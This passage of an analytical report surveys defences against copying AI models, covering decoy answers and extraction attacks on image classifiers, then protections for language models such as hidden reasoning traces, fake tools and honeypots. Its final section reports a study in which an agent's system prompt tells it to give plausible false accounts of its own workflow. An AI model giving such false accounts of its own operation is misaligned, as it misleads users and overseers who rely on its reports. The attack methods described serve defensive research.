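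Other clues identify individual false answers. The analysis of them here follows from the published constructions and doesn't come from experiments.

Shafran and colleagues describe a decoy that draws fresh logits for every query. Since a real network's answers don't change, the attacker can send each picture twice and discard it if the replies differ. Sending 50,000 pictures a second time would have cost $5 at Amazon's price. Rounding the probabilities hides many of the differences, because most confident answers round to 100%. But in Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 model, one answer in ten had a logit margin below 3.9, or at most 98% confidence. If the decoy's draws are similar, ten repeats would expose about two-thirds of its answers. The test fails if the service returns only hard labels, because the nearest anchor always gives the same class.

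If the decoy computes its random draw from the picture and a secret key, exact repeats get the same answer, but similar pictures get unrelated draws. An attacker can test for this by changing one pixel by a single brightness level. The real model's probabilities hardly move, while the decoy's come from a new draw. This test takes no more queries than sending the same picture twice. The builder could instead fix one set of logits for each region, but then thousands of different pictures would get probabilities that match to the last decimal place, which is just as suspicious.

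A better method is to compute the logits from the picture's position among the anchors or region centres:

z_k(x) = −s × (squared distance from x's features to the nearest centre with class k)

The scale s sets the typical confidence. The nearest centre still decides the class, but the logits now change gradually, and two classes tie at a fake boundary as they do at a real one. The ten-class decoy described earlier could use this formula to avoid jumping between confident answers. But its confidence would fall below the gate's threshold near the fake boundaries, and the attacker could discard those answers.

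The output still jumps where the gate switches from one model to the other. Suppose the attacker gradually blends a cat photograph that passes the gate into a bus photograph that doesn't. In an ordinary network, the top class can change only where two classes tie, so its confidence there is at most 50%. In the hybrid, the confidence in "cat" falls to 90% and the next answer may be "frog" at 99%. Pixels have 256 brightness levels, so the attacker can locate the switch to within one level per pixel by halving the interval eight times.

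Kariyappa and Qureshi blend the two models' answers near the threshold, which in principle removes this jump, but a small change to the picture could still move it from one side of their narrow band to the other. Lowering ν from 1000 to 100 would widen the band to about nine percentage points and make it much harder to skip. However, more answers would then include some of the real model's probabilities, and more customers would get answers diluted by the decoy.

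An attacker can also check whether answers are plausible. A classifier for everyday objects might mislabel a bus as a truck, but it would rarely assign 99% probability to "frog". The attacker can use a public image classifier to flag such answers without sending more queries to the target model. The decoy could return more plausible classes, but these would reveal something about the real answer. This check is less useful for specialised tasks such as grading eye disease, because few attackers have another model to compare the answers against.

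### Attacks that work without finding the decoy

In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), Wang, Li and colleagues made good copies of defended models without trying to identify false answers. Their attack uses only hard labels. The attacker trains a first copy, finds the part of each picture that most influenced the copy's answer, covers that part with random pixels, and sends some of the altered pictures to the real model. If covering a hummingbird's head changes the answer to another species, the attacker learns that the model treats the two species as similar, which a single hard label would not show.

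The attack also uses the copy to label extra pictures. It makes several versions of each picture with random parts covered, averages the copy's predictions for them, and trains the next copy on these averages along with the real model's labels. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 model after 30,000 queries with ImageNet photographs.

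| Defence and setting | Customers' accuracy | Copy, Knockoff Nets | Copy, erasing attack | Copy, erasing attack without self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% | 61.8% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% | 76.5% |

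At a threshold of 0.9, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy by 19.5 points and the accuracy customers received by 6.4 points. Against the erasing attack, it lowered the copy's accuracy by only 6.1 points, less than customers lost.

Most of the difference comes from self-distillation, which *Black-Box Dissector* credits with keeping the copy from memorising wrong labels. The difference may also arise because the attack tends to select altered pictures that the copy classifies confidently. The real model probably classifies many of them confidently too, so they would pass the gate. The accuracy figures don't separate the two effects, so a builder who repeats the test should also count how many queries the gate diverts.

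Data-free extraction also works when the model doesn't return probabilities. The attack of Sanyal and colleagues (2022) trains its image generator with the copy's derivatives, so it doesn't have to estimate the real model's. It starts with computer-drawn pictures of random shapes and rewards the generator for covering all classes evenly. With 8 million queries, it copied a CIFAR-10 model that had 95.6% accuracy, and the copy reached 84.5%. When photographs from 40 unrelated classes replaced the shapes, the copy reached 92.1%.

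Hard-label attackers can't use confidence scores as clues, but defences that alter only the probabilities don't affect them. A decoy can still hurt them by giving false classes if the gate catches the generated pictures. Cheng and colleagues tested this attack, as described earlier, against defences without a gate, so their results don't show how well it would work against a decoy.

### Attacks that undo altered answers

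Attackers who know how a defence alters answers can try to undo the changes before training their copy. In one such attack, D-DAE (2023), the attacker trains several small models, applies the defence to their answers, and trains a network to turn the altered answers back into the originals. The attacker then passes the service's answers through this network.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Bayes attack. For each altered answer, the attack finds all the original answers that the defence would have turned into that altered answer, then averages them. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess. If a defence adds fresh noise to every answer, the attacker first repeats the query and averages the answers to remove the noise.

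A complete search takes too much computing, so Tang and colleagues tested a partial version that treats each query separately and tries only candidates near the true original answer. The next table compares this version with D-DAE. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from other collections. Adaptive Misinformation slightly lowered customers' accuracy, and the other defences left it unchanged.

| Real model | Copy, no defence | Adaptive Misinformation: answers unchanged | With D-DAE | With partial Bayes | Prediction poisoning: answers unchanged | With D-DAE | With partial Bayes |
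|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 83.0% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Birds | 71.3% | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% |

D-DAE recovered much of the accuracy that the copy had lost to prediction poisoning, because the altered answers still depended on the originals. Against Adaptive Misinformation, which takes its misleading answers from a separate network, D-DAE usually made the copy worse. Those answers contain less of the original for an attacker to recover, which is a point in favour of decoys.

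The partial Bayes attack's results are an upper limit on what a real attacker could do. The attack seems to defeat both defences, but it searches only candidates near the true answer, which a real attacker wouldn't know. This restriction matters most against a decoy. If the decoy's answer doesn't depend on the real one, every candidate that fails the gate fits equally well, so the average ends up near the truth whatever the decoy returned. The restriction probably explains much of the bird copy's 71.6%, which is slightly higher than without any defence.

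Without that attack, the decoy worked well on the birds, lowering the copy's accuracy from 71.3% to 52.1% while customers lost one point. A copy trained only on top classes reached 27.3%, compared with 49.1% when the model was undefended. On CIFAR-10, the best copy that didn't use the true answers still reached 84.8%. The gate probably let many of those photographs through, even though the threshold was 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the birds.

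### ModelGuard and the limits of keeping the top class

Tang and colleagues designed their own defence, ModelGuard, to resist recovery. They started from a lower limit on the attacker's error. For N queries and C classes,

expected squared error ≥ N × C / (2πe) × exp(2h / (N × C))

where h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the attacker still is about the real answers after seeing the altered ones. The limit holds for every recovery method. Raising h is equivalent to reducing the mutual information between real and altered answers, the same quantity that measures a decoy's leakage.

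One version, ModelGuard-S, gives many different real answers the same replacement. It works as follows:

1. Keep an ordered list of past answers for each top class.
2. When a new query arrives, compute the real answer and go through the list for its top class.
3. Return the first stored answer whose probabilities differ from the real ones by no more than ε in total.
4. If none is close enough, return the real answer and add it to the end of the list.

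The system returns the first match in its list of stored answers, so a repeated query always gets the same reply. If it returned the closest stored answer instead, the reply could change as the list grew, and the change would show an attacker that the real answer lay between two stored ones.

In the tests, ε was 1. Suppose the first cat picture gets 100% for "cat". A later answer with cat probability p differs from it by 2 × (1 − p), which is at most 1 when p is 50% or more, so all those answers get the same reply. ModelGuard-S is then almost the same as returning only the top class (hard labels). On the 256 kinds of object, the best copy from any attack reached 75.2%, compared with 75.8% with hard labels. Customers get somewhat better probabilities than they would from hard labels.

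The other version, ModelGuard-W, is designed for an attacker who won't try to recover the original probabilities. It returns probabilities that mislead the copy as much as ε allows without changing the top class. The object copy reached only 56.0% when trained on these answers, but 72.5% when the attacker ignored the probabilities. Both versions always give the true top class, so neither can return a false one for diverted queries, as a decoy does. They would suit an owner who can't accept any false top classes.

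### QUEEN and the need to read every row

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed *QUEEN* to damage copies more severely. It measures how much of the real model's feature space an attacker has explored. It maps features to a plane, where each class has a centre and a surrounding circle. Each query inside the circle covers a small disc of radius r, and queries near the centre count for more because pictures there proved more useful for training. QUEEN leaves the model's answers unaltered until the discs cover a set share of the circle.

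After that, the system tries to reverse the copy's training. With cross-entropy loss, an answer y pushes the copy's logits in proportion to h − y, where h is the copy's current set of probabilities. To reverse the push, the altered answer ỹ must satisfy

h − ỹ = −(h − y), so ỹ = 2h − y

If the copy gives three classes 50%, 30% and 20% and the real answer is 80%, 10% and 10%, the service returns 20%, 50% and 30%. This changes the top class and trains the copy to move away from the right answer. When the formula gives negative probabilities, the service uses the closest valid answer. It doesn't know h, so it averages the outputs of several networks, each trained on part of the owner's data.

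Queries outside the circles get a milder change that keeps the top class but makes the model look undecided. (The paper's prose moves these queries' features towards the most distant class centre, but its formula moves them away from it.)

The published CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from another collection.

| How the attacker uses the answers | Copy, no defence | Copy, QUEEN |
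|---|---|---|
| Trains on them unchanged | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| Keeps only the top class | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Averages answers to altered versions of each picture | 65.4% | 10.0% |
| Undoes the changes with D-DAE | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| Undoes them with D-DAE+, a variant trained on the Bayes attack's table | 87.4% | 50.2% |
| Undoes them with partial Bayes | 87.4% | 84.2% |

An attacker who ignores the probabilities gets 81.2%, with no extra queries and almost no effort. The 10% in the top row, which is what guessing would give, therefore overstates the protection. An attacker could also easily notice a copy stuck at 10% by testing it on a handful of labelled pictures, and would soon try something else.

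QUEEN lowered customers' accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%. Excluding the partial Bayes figure, which is an upper limit, it lowered the best copy's accuracy by more, from 87.4% to 81.2%. But returning only hard labels would have held a simple copy to 83.8% without lowering customers' accuracy. Compared with hard labels, QUEEN lowered the copy's accuracy by a further 2.6 points and customers' accuracy by 2.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is limited when an attacker can restore the correct top class.

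The method may also be vulnerable to repeated queries. It picks some of its stand-in networks at random for each query, so the same picture can get different altered answers. Always using the same networks would prevent this.

### Stronger attackers than the usual tests assume

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that the data-free attacks all queried inefficiently. For their own attack, they generated images with Stable Diffusion, chose the most useful ones by active learning, and requested only hard labels. The original CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy, and their copy reached 78.5% with 10,000 queries and 68.3% with 1,000. Earlier data-free attacks had used millions of queries.

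The attacker started with a copy already trained on ImageNet and an image generator trained on a vast collection of pictures. Both are free to download, so a realistic test should include them. The real model assigned about 91% of the generated pictures to the intended class, so most of them would probably pass a confidence gate and never reach a decoy. *DiMEx*, the 2026 attack described earlier, uses the same kind of generator.

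Oliynyk and colleagues also tested two defences that changed about 1% of the predicted labels. In most cases the copy lost no more than one point. They didn't test a decoy behind a gate, but the result shows that a few scattered wrong labels do little to harm the copy.

Pretraining also changes the baseline. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Shafran and colleagues' copy reached 79.2%, while Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained copy reached 89.1%. The networks and training methods differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But a test that starts with a weak copy makes unrelated queries seem more valuable than they are, and so exaggerates how much a decoy can take away from the attacker.

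### A test procedure

The procedure below combines these lessons for an image classifier.

1. Give the attacker the source code of the gate and the decoy, the public networks they use, and the real model's architecture. Withhold the weights, the training data and any secret keys.

2. Set the attacker's prior knowledge at 0%, 1% and 5% of the training set. Add unrelated photographs and pictures from a public image generator. Allow a few dozen labelled pictures for checking progress, and don't let the attacker choose settings on the final test set. In the tests of Oliynyk and colleagues, copies trained on generated pictures scored over 90% on the attacker's own validation pictures but only 66% to 79% on real ones.

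3. Set budgets in money as well as queries, because clues such as repeats use up part of the budget. Try 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and several million for attacks that generate pictures as they go.

4. Train the baselines. One copy should use only the attacker's own data with correct labels. Another should use the same pictures with the hybrid's labels, to show how much harm the gate's false positives do. Then copy the undefended model with every attack. Start all copies from the same pretrained network.

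5. Run each attack on the hybrid with soft labels and with hard labels. The difference matters most to attackers with little data. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, soft labels raised a copy from 26.4% to 47.2% when the attacker had 1% of the data and added random images, but only from 81.3% to 82.6% with 10%.

6. Let the attacker filter and repair the answers. Include at least confidence filtering, repeated and slightly altered queries, self-distillation, D-DAE, and a reconstruction of the decoy from public parts. Report the best copy. Wang and colleagues, in their *Model Privacy* framework, likewise judge a defence by its worst case when the owner doesn't know the attacker's method.

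7. If the gate keeps a record of each account, spread the queries over 10 and 1,000 accounts as well, since this can defeat such detectors.

8. Measure each copy's accuracy on the real task and its agreement with the real model, both on in-distribution pictures. Use the real model's own answers for agreement, because agreement with the hybrid also rewards a copy for learning the decoy. In one test by Oliynyk and colleagues, a copy reproduced 98% of the real model's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes. Low agreement may therefore reflect an inaccurate real model rather than a good defence.

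9. Measure accuracy and false positives for honest users, including customers whose pictures come from other cameras or collections.

10. Repeat everything at least five times, with new random choices for both the copy and the decoy. On 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points from the choice of pictures alone. In *Black-Box Dissector*, the standard deviation over five runs was at most half a point, but redrawing a decoy's regions could cause larger differences.

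One useful summary is the share of the benefit of copying that the decoy removes:

share removed = (U − D) / (U − B)

Here U is the accuracy of the best copy of the undefended model, D is the accuracy of the best copy with the decoy in place, and B is the accuracy of a copy trained only on the attacker's data. If these are 85%, 76% and 70%, the service's answers added 15 points to the accuracy of the attacker's copy, and the decoy removes nine of them, or 60%. The decoy can't usefully remove more than 100%, because the attacker can always use the copy trained only on their own data. The owner can then compare the nine points with what customers lost.

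### Signs of a weak evaluation

A reader can often spot an unreliable result without repeating the experiment. These signs call for caution:

- **The main claim is about an attacker who never adapts.** If a paper doesn't report what happens when the attacker uses only the top class, the defence may do no more than spoil the probabilities. Carlini's break of the trapdoor defence, described earlier, shows how quickly a determined attacker can overturn such a result.
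- **The attack does badly even without a defence.** The picture-averaging attack gave Chen and colleagues an undefended copy with 65.4% accuracy. Tang and colleagues reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 with an attack of the same name and the same number of queries. A defence that stops the weaker version hasn't proved much.
- **A rival defence appears in its weaker form.** The comparison in *QUEEN* uses ModelGuard-W, on the grounds that it usually works better. In the original tests, ModelGuard-S held the best copy to a lower accuracy on all four datasets.
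- **Removing information appears to help the attacker a lot.** With Jacobian-based augmentation, Chen and colleagues report a copy with 63.5% accuracy from full answers and 73.6% from answers rounded to one decimal place. A gap of ten points in that direction suggests an error or large variation between runs.
- **The paper ranks defences by tiny differences.** Tang and colleagues fixed the random choice of query pictures, which makes comparisons fairer but hides how much the results depend on that choice. The 0.6 points between ModelGuard-S and hard labels on the object model could easily be chance.
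- **The defences cost customers different amounts.** A stricter gate nearly always produces a worse copy, so a comparison is fair only if honest users lose about the same under each defence.
- **All the attack queries look strange.** If a test uses only noise or pictures from a very different collection, it says little about attackers who can generate realistic ones.

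## Decoys for language models

Companies that sell access to language models usually call copying a model by querying it "distillation". In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines it as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The procedure is the same as for copying an image classifier, but decoys are much harder to build when the answers are text.

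### What changes when the answers are text

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, so a builder can add fake boundaries among inputs that customers never send. A language model has no single decision boundary. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many thousands, and a question can have many correct answers. A decoy for a language model has to be a whole plausible passage that is wrong about something that matters, while a decoy for a classifier only has to be the wrong class name.

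The gate also can't rely on out-of-distribution queries to identify attackers. People who copy language models want answers about programming, data analysis or mathematics, which customers also ask about. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the prompts its staff have seen, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. An ordinary customer might well send the same prompt, and it looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. These attackers have plenty of in-distribution inputs, so a gate that judges one query at a time can't stop them.

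Attackers particularly want reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. This is a little like the way soft labels contain more information than hard labels.

OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports on an internal OpenAI study of how much reasoning traces help in copying a model. OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained model on another model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy saw the exact traces, and the other saw only what customers see: the final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning. The copy with exact traces usually did better at first. After further training, it led only at the highest level of computing power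 tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. Hiding the traces therefore puts the attacker at some disadvantage, but the visible answers are still good training material.

How much an attacker gains also depends on the skill they want to copy. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a laboratory with no training process of its own for a skill can improve enormously with a little data from the leading model.

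It is also harder to protect honest users from a language model's decoys. Many customers of an image classifier use only the top class, so the owner can distort the probabilities without their noticing. But customers of a language model read the whole answer, run the code it contains or copy its figures into a report, so a decoy can annoy them with a misplaced sentence or mislead them with a false one. Silent errors, which made a decoy hard to justify for retinal scans, are a danger in every serious use of a general-purpose assistant.

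### Fake tools in leaked code

Anthropic's plans for a decoy became public by accident on 31 March 2026, when the company left a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming agent. The file led readers to the program's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the leak included nearly 2,000 files and quotes a spokesperson who blamed human error.

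A programming agent sends the model a list of tools it can use, such as one for reading files or one for running commands. alex000kim, who examined Claude Code's leaked code, found an anti-distillation setting. When it was on, the program added a request for "fake_tools" to the messages it sent to Anthropic's server. The setting depended on a separate feature switch and applied only to sessions in Anthropic's command-line program.

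Only the user's side of the system leaked, so the code doesn't show what the server does with the request. alex000kim plausibly suggests that the server adds definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone who records the traffic will train a copy on polluted data. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how often the setting was on or whether it harmed a copy.

The explanation also leaves unclear how the fake tools would pollute an attacker's recording of the traffic. If the server adds the tool definitions after the request arrives, they never appear in the recording. The fake tools could then pollute it only through the model's answers, for instance if the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. An honest user's session would contain the same failed attempt, and if the server removed it to spare honest users, it would remove it from the attacker's recording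 too.

The same code contains a measure that hides information instead of falsifying it. The server summarises what the model writes between tool calls and returns the summary with a cryptographic signature. On the next turn, the server can use the signature to restore the original text. Anyone who records the traffic gets only the summaries. In the leaked version, this measure applied only to Anthropic's own staff.

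alex000kim estimated that a serious copier could find ways around both measures after about an hour with the source code, and concluded that the real protection was probably legal. If so, the fake tools fail Russinovich's requirement that a decoy stay useful after attackers learn about it.

### How laboratories protect reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. Model-Guardian's cut-off at 50,000 queries would have missed a typical account. Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model during that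 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

At that point, Anthropic relied mainly on detection, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other companies. It was also developing safeguards that, like decoys, were meant to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

The measures that Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 mostly protect reasoning traces. The way OpenAI stores traces helps explain why these measures work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI gives the trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep it. Attackers didn't break the encryption, but some tried to recover the contents by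 using blocks outside the conversations they came from.

Anthropic responded by restricting where a trace can go. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists several restrictions, which differ between models:

- Developers with accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.
- Older models, which have weaker protection, can't read traces from newer ones.
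- Only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and that Anthropic bans persistent abusers, caps their usage or bills them for blocked queries. The billing began on 24 September.

Anthropic's own measurements show that these changes reduced the data that copiers harvested by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure covers reasoning taken from Anthropic's platform, so it doesn't measure how much worse any copy became or account for attackers who went elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cites anonymous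 sources who believe the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, but nobody has published evidence confirming this.

Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, far lower than the rates of the confidence gates for image models. But the classifier has an easier task, because it looks for attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which few honest users make. Even one mistake in 1,000 would affect many queries on a busy service, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that honest users may have to pay for a query that the filter wrongly blocked. Several developers also had to change their software to comply with the new rules. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working.

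OpenAI published results for a similar set of measures on 20 November 2026. It trained its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, added classifiers that check both queries and answers, and limited the reuse of reasoning traces across conversations, models and organisations. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that GPT-6.2 Astra ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed from it.

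OpenAI tested the measures with automated attacks from six attacker models, which adapted to the system's responses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives both sets of results:

| Reasoning the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
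| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI recorded 16,000 extraction requests during spikes on two days in July. If each had been an attempt at an earlier trace with the same chance of success, they would have recovered about 8,640 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But the attackers in this test adapted, so it is stronger evidence than most published tests of decoys for image models. The test measures the recovery of hidden reasoning, not the quality of a copy trained on ordinary answers.

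### Hiding, blocking and the queries of real customers

Most of these measures either hide reasoning or block attackers:

| Measure | What it does to a copier | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in place of full reasoning | Hides the details | They see less of how the model reached its answer |
| Limits on where a trace can go | Hides reasoning that an attacker might otherwise recover | Some developers have to change their software |
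| Classifiers and refusals | Block requests for reasoning | Some lose an answer because of a false positive |
| Account bans and usage caps | Block further queries | Anyone wrongly identified loses access |
| Charges for blocked queries | Make repeated attempts expensive | Some pay for a query that got no answer |
| Fake tools | Mislead the copier, if alex000kim is right about the server | Unknown |

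The fake tools are the only decoy in the table and the only measure for which nobody has reported a result. Companies have good reason to prefer hiding and blocking, because these don't give honest users false answers.

None of the other measures changes the final answers, so an attacker can still collect them by sending queries that look ordinary or by forwarding real ones from customers. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's finding that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. The customers had genuine questions, so the content of their requests would not trigger a gate. Anthropic could detect the operation only from signs such as links between the accounts.

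An attacker could also buy saved conversations from honest users and train a copy on them. Gates and account checks would not detect this, because the attacker would send no queries. The conversations would contain the real model's answers, since the queries came from legitimate customers. Only a defence that alters the answers every customer receives can affect such a copy.

### Reasoning that is bad to learn from

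*Antidistillation sampling* changes how a model picks each token of its reasoning, so that the trace still leads to a good answer but is poor training data for a copy. It applies the idea behind gradient redirection, Mazeika and colleagues' method for image classifiers, to text.

A language model normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) adjusts those probabilities by giving each possible token a score:

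score = log(real model's probability) / τ + λ × harm

Here τ is the usual temperature, and λ sets how strongly the defence favours harmful tokens. The harm is an estimate of how much worse a copy would get at its task if it trained on that token. To estimate it, the owner takes a stand-in for the copy and makes a second version whose weights have moved a small step ε in the direction that increases its errors:

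harm ≈ (log(worse version's probability) − log(stand-in's probability)) / ε

A token that is more likely under the worse version is a bad one to learn from. The service converts the scores back into probabilities and picks a token.

Suppose the real model gives token A a probability of 70% and token B 30%, with τ and λ both set to 1. If the estimated harm is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the new probabilities are 46% and 54%. B becomes the more likely choice because the real model already gave it a substantial probability. A token with a very low original probability would need a much larger harm value to be picked, so most of the trace still reads normally.

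In tests on mathematics problems, copies trained on altered traces did much worse than copies trained on ordinary traces from a real model with the same accuracy. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of its authors reported that when the real model solved 80% of the problems, the copy's accuracy was 62% with ordinary sampling and about 45% with the defence. Because the real model was held at 80% in both cases, an owner should also check how far that is below its normal accuracy.

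Honest readers might notice the altered text. The talk describes traces that mostly make sense but contain occasional fragments that don't belong, such as computer-protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that an attacker could get around the defence by writing filters. For example, an attacker could ask another language model to rewrite each trace without anything irrelevant, which might remove much of the harm.

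This method is less useful to a company that already hides its model's reasoning, because customers and copiers see only a summary. It would suit an owner who wants customers to see the full trace and can tolerate some strange passages. Such an owner could also rewrite each trace after the model has finished, as the summaries in Claude Code do. The text would then read normally but lose some detail.

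### True answers that waste queries

The knowledge honeypot, proposed in June 2026, tries to use up an attacker's query budget on facts that are true but useless, rather than giving false answers. *Let Them Steal*, the paper whose game between owner and attacker was described earlier, builds one for each field the model serves. The medical honeypot, for instance, contains obsolete ideas such as the theory of bodily humours.

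The design depends on how some attackers choose their questions. They look for names and concepts in each answer and then ask about those that the copy finds most unfamiliar. The defence uses this habit as follows:

1. A language model proposes obscure topics in the field. The builder discards any that overlap with the terms used in real tasks or that noticeably improve a test model on those tasks.
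2. The builder links the remaining 1,500 topics so that the answer about each one mentions three others.
3. The service gives each query a suspicion score, based on its length, on words such as "define" or "explain", and on how long the session has lasted.
4. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence to its normal answer that mentions a honeypot topic.
5. If the attacker asks about that topic, the answer leads to three more.

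The tests used GPT-4.1 as the real model and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as the copy. After 500 queries, the honeypot lowered the average agreement between the two from 44.0% to 37.8% across five sets of medical, financial and legal questions. In a medical test with 200 queries, the service detected the attack at the fifth query, and over 90% of the later queries went to honeypot topics.

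A false positive does little harm, because the customer gets the real answer followed by one irrelevant but accurate sentence. This is an advantage over other decoys. The service also flagged none of 8,242 honest queries. But those queries were separate exam questions, and the suspicion score rises during a session, so the test may understate false positives in long sessions. In another test with heavy users, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6.

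The published score is also hard to reproduce. It divides the number of queries so far by the attacker's total budget, which a real model owner wouldn't know. With a budget of 500, and if the keyword signal can't exceed one, the score for long queries that contain the listed words starts at 0.50 and takes about 70 queries to pass 0.6. Detection at the fifth query would require a keyword signal above one.

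The defence depends heavily on the attacker behaving as expected. In medical tests, the honeypot lowered agreement by about eight percentage points when the attacker took new questions from earlier answers. It lowered it by 4.4 points when the attacker chose from a prepared pool of questions, and had almost no effect when the questions were fixed in advance. Splitting 500 queries over several sessions also weakened it:

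| Sessions | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 points |
| 2 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points |

The last figure has a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs, so it may not reflect a real effect. Some attempts to avoid the honeypot backfired. When the attacker filtered out answers that seemed irrelevant, agreement fell by 10 to 16 points because the filter also removed many useful answers.

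The honeypot can also absorb only about 1,500 queries, far fewer than real campaigns send. The gap between defended and undefended copies narrowed from 11.3 points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000, and an attacker with 20,000 accounts and millions of queries would hardly notice the defense. It also hides nothing, because the real model still answers every question about a useful topic.

### False descriptions of an agent

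An agent such as Claude Code gets its value from both its language model and its scaffolding, the software that plans a task, gives parts of it to helper agents, chooses tools and manages memory. A competitor who learned how the scaffolding works could rebuild it around another model.

In *Agent Harness Distillation*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple decoy for scaffolding. They added a permanent instruction to the agent's system prompt, the text the model reads before every task. The instruction tells the agent to treat any request about its internal organisation or workflow as attempted theft. The agent should still complete the user's task correctly, but invent a plausible, false description of how it did so.

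The experiment covered three agents, each with two language models, and compared what an attacker learned with the agent's own logs. The decoy reduced the share of recovered details that were correct from 83.3% to 47.7%. The share that contradicted the logs rose from 12.4% to 43.9%, so most of the change came from false details rather than missing ones. The agents' accuracy on their tasks was practically unchanged, at 81.0% without the decoy and 81.9% with it.

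The effect varied a lot between agents. With the language model DeepSeek-V4, the share of correct details fell from 73.9% to 28.3% for the agent Oh-My-Pi but only from 93.9% to 77.6% for Hermes.

A further test removed the agents and gave five language models a description of the scaffolding, with and without instructions to protect it. With the instructions, the average share of correct details fell only from 69.1% to 60.9%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.6, which fell from 58.5% to 31.9%, while the average for the other four fell from 71.8% to 68.1%. A builder who relies on such an instruction therefore has to test it on the exact model and agent that will use it.

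Cui and colleagues want the false descriptions to differ each time, so that an attacker can't combine them into a coherent picture. This may be a mistake, because their own attack repeats each question and keeps only the details that appear in most of the answers. If the agent gives a different false description each time but sometimes gives a true one, the true details are the most likely to recur. A consistent false description would survive this check. Image decoys should likewise give the same answer to the same picture.

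They also measured only the descriptions the attacker recovered, and didn't report how well an agent built from the false ones would work. The attacker can compare the rebuilt agent with the original on a set of tasks and discard changes that make it worse, so some of the false descriptions would probably do no lasting harm.

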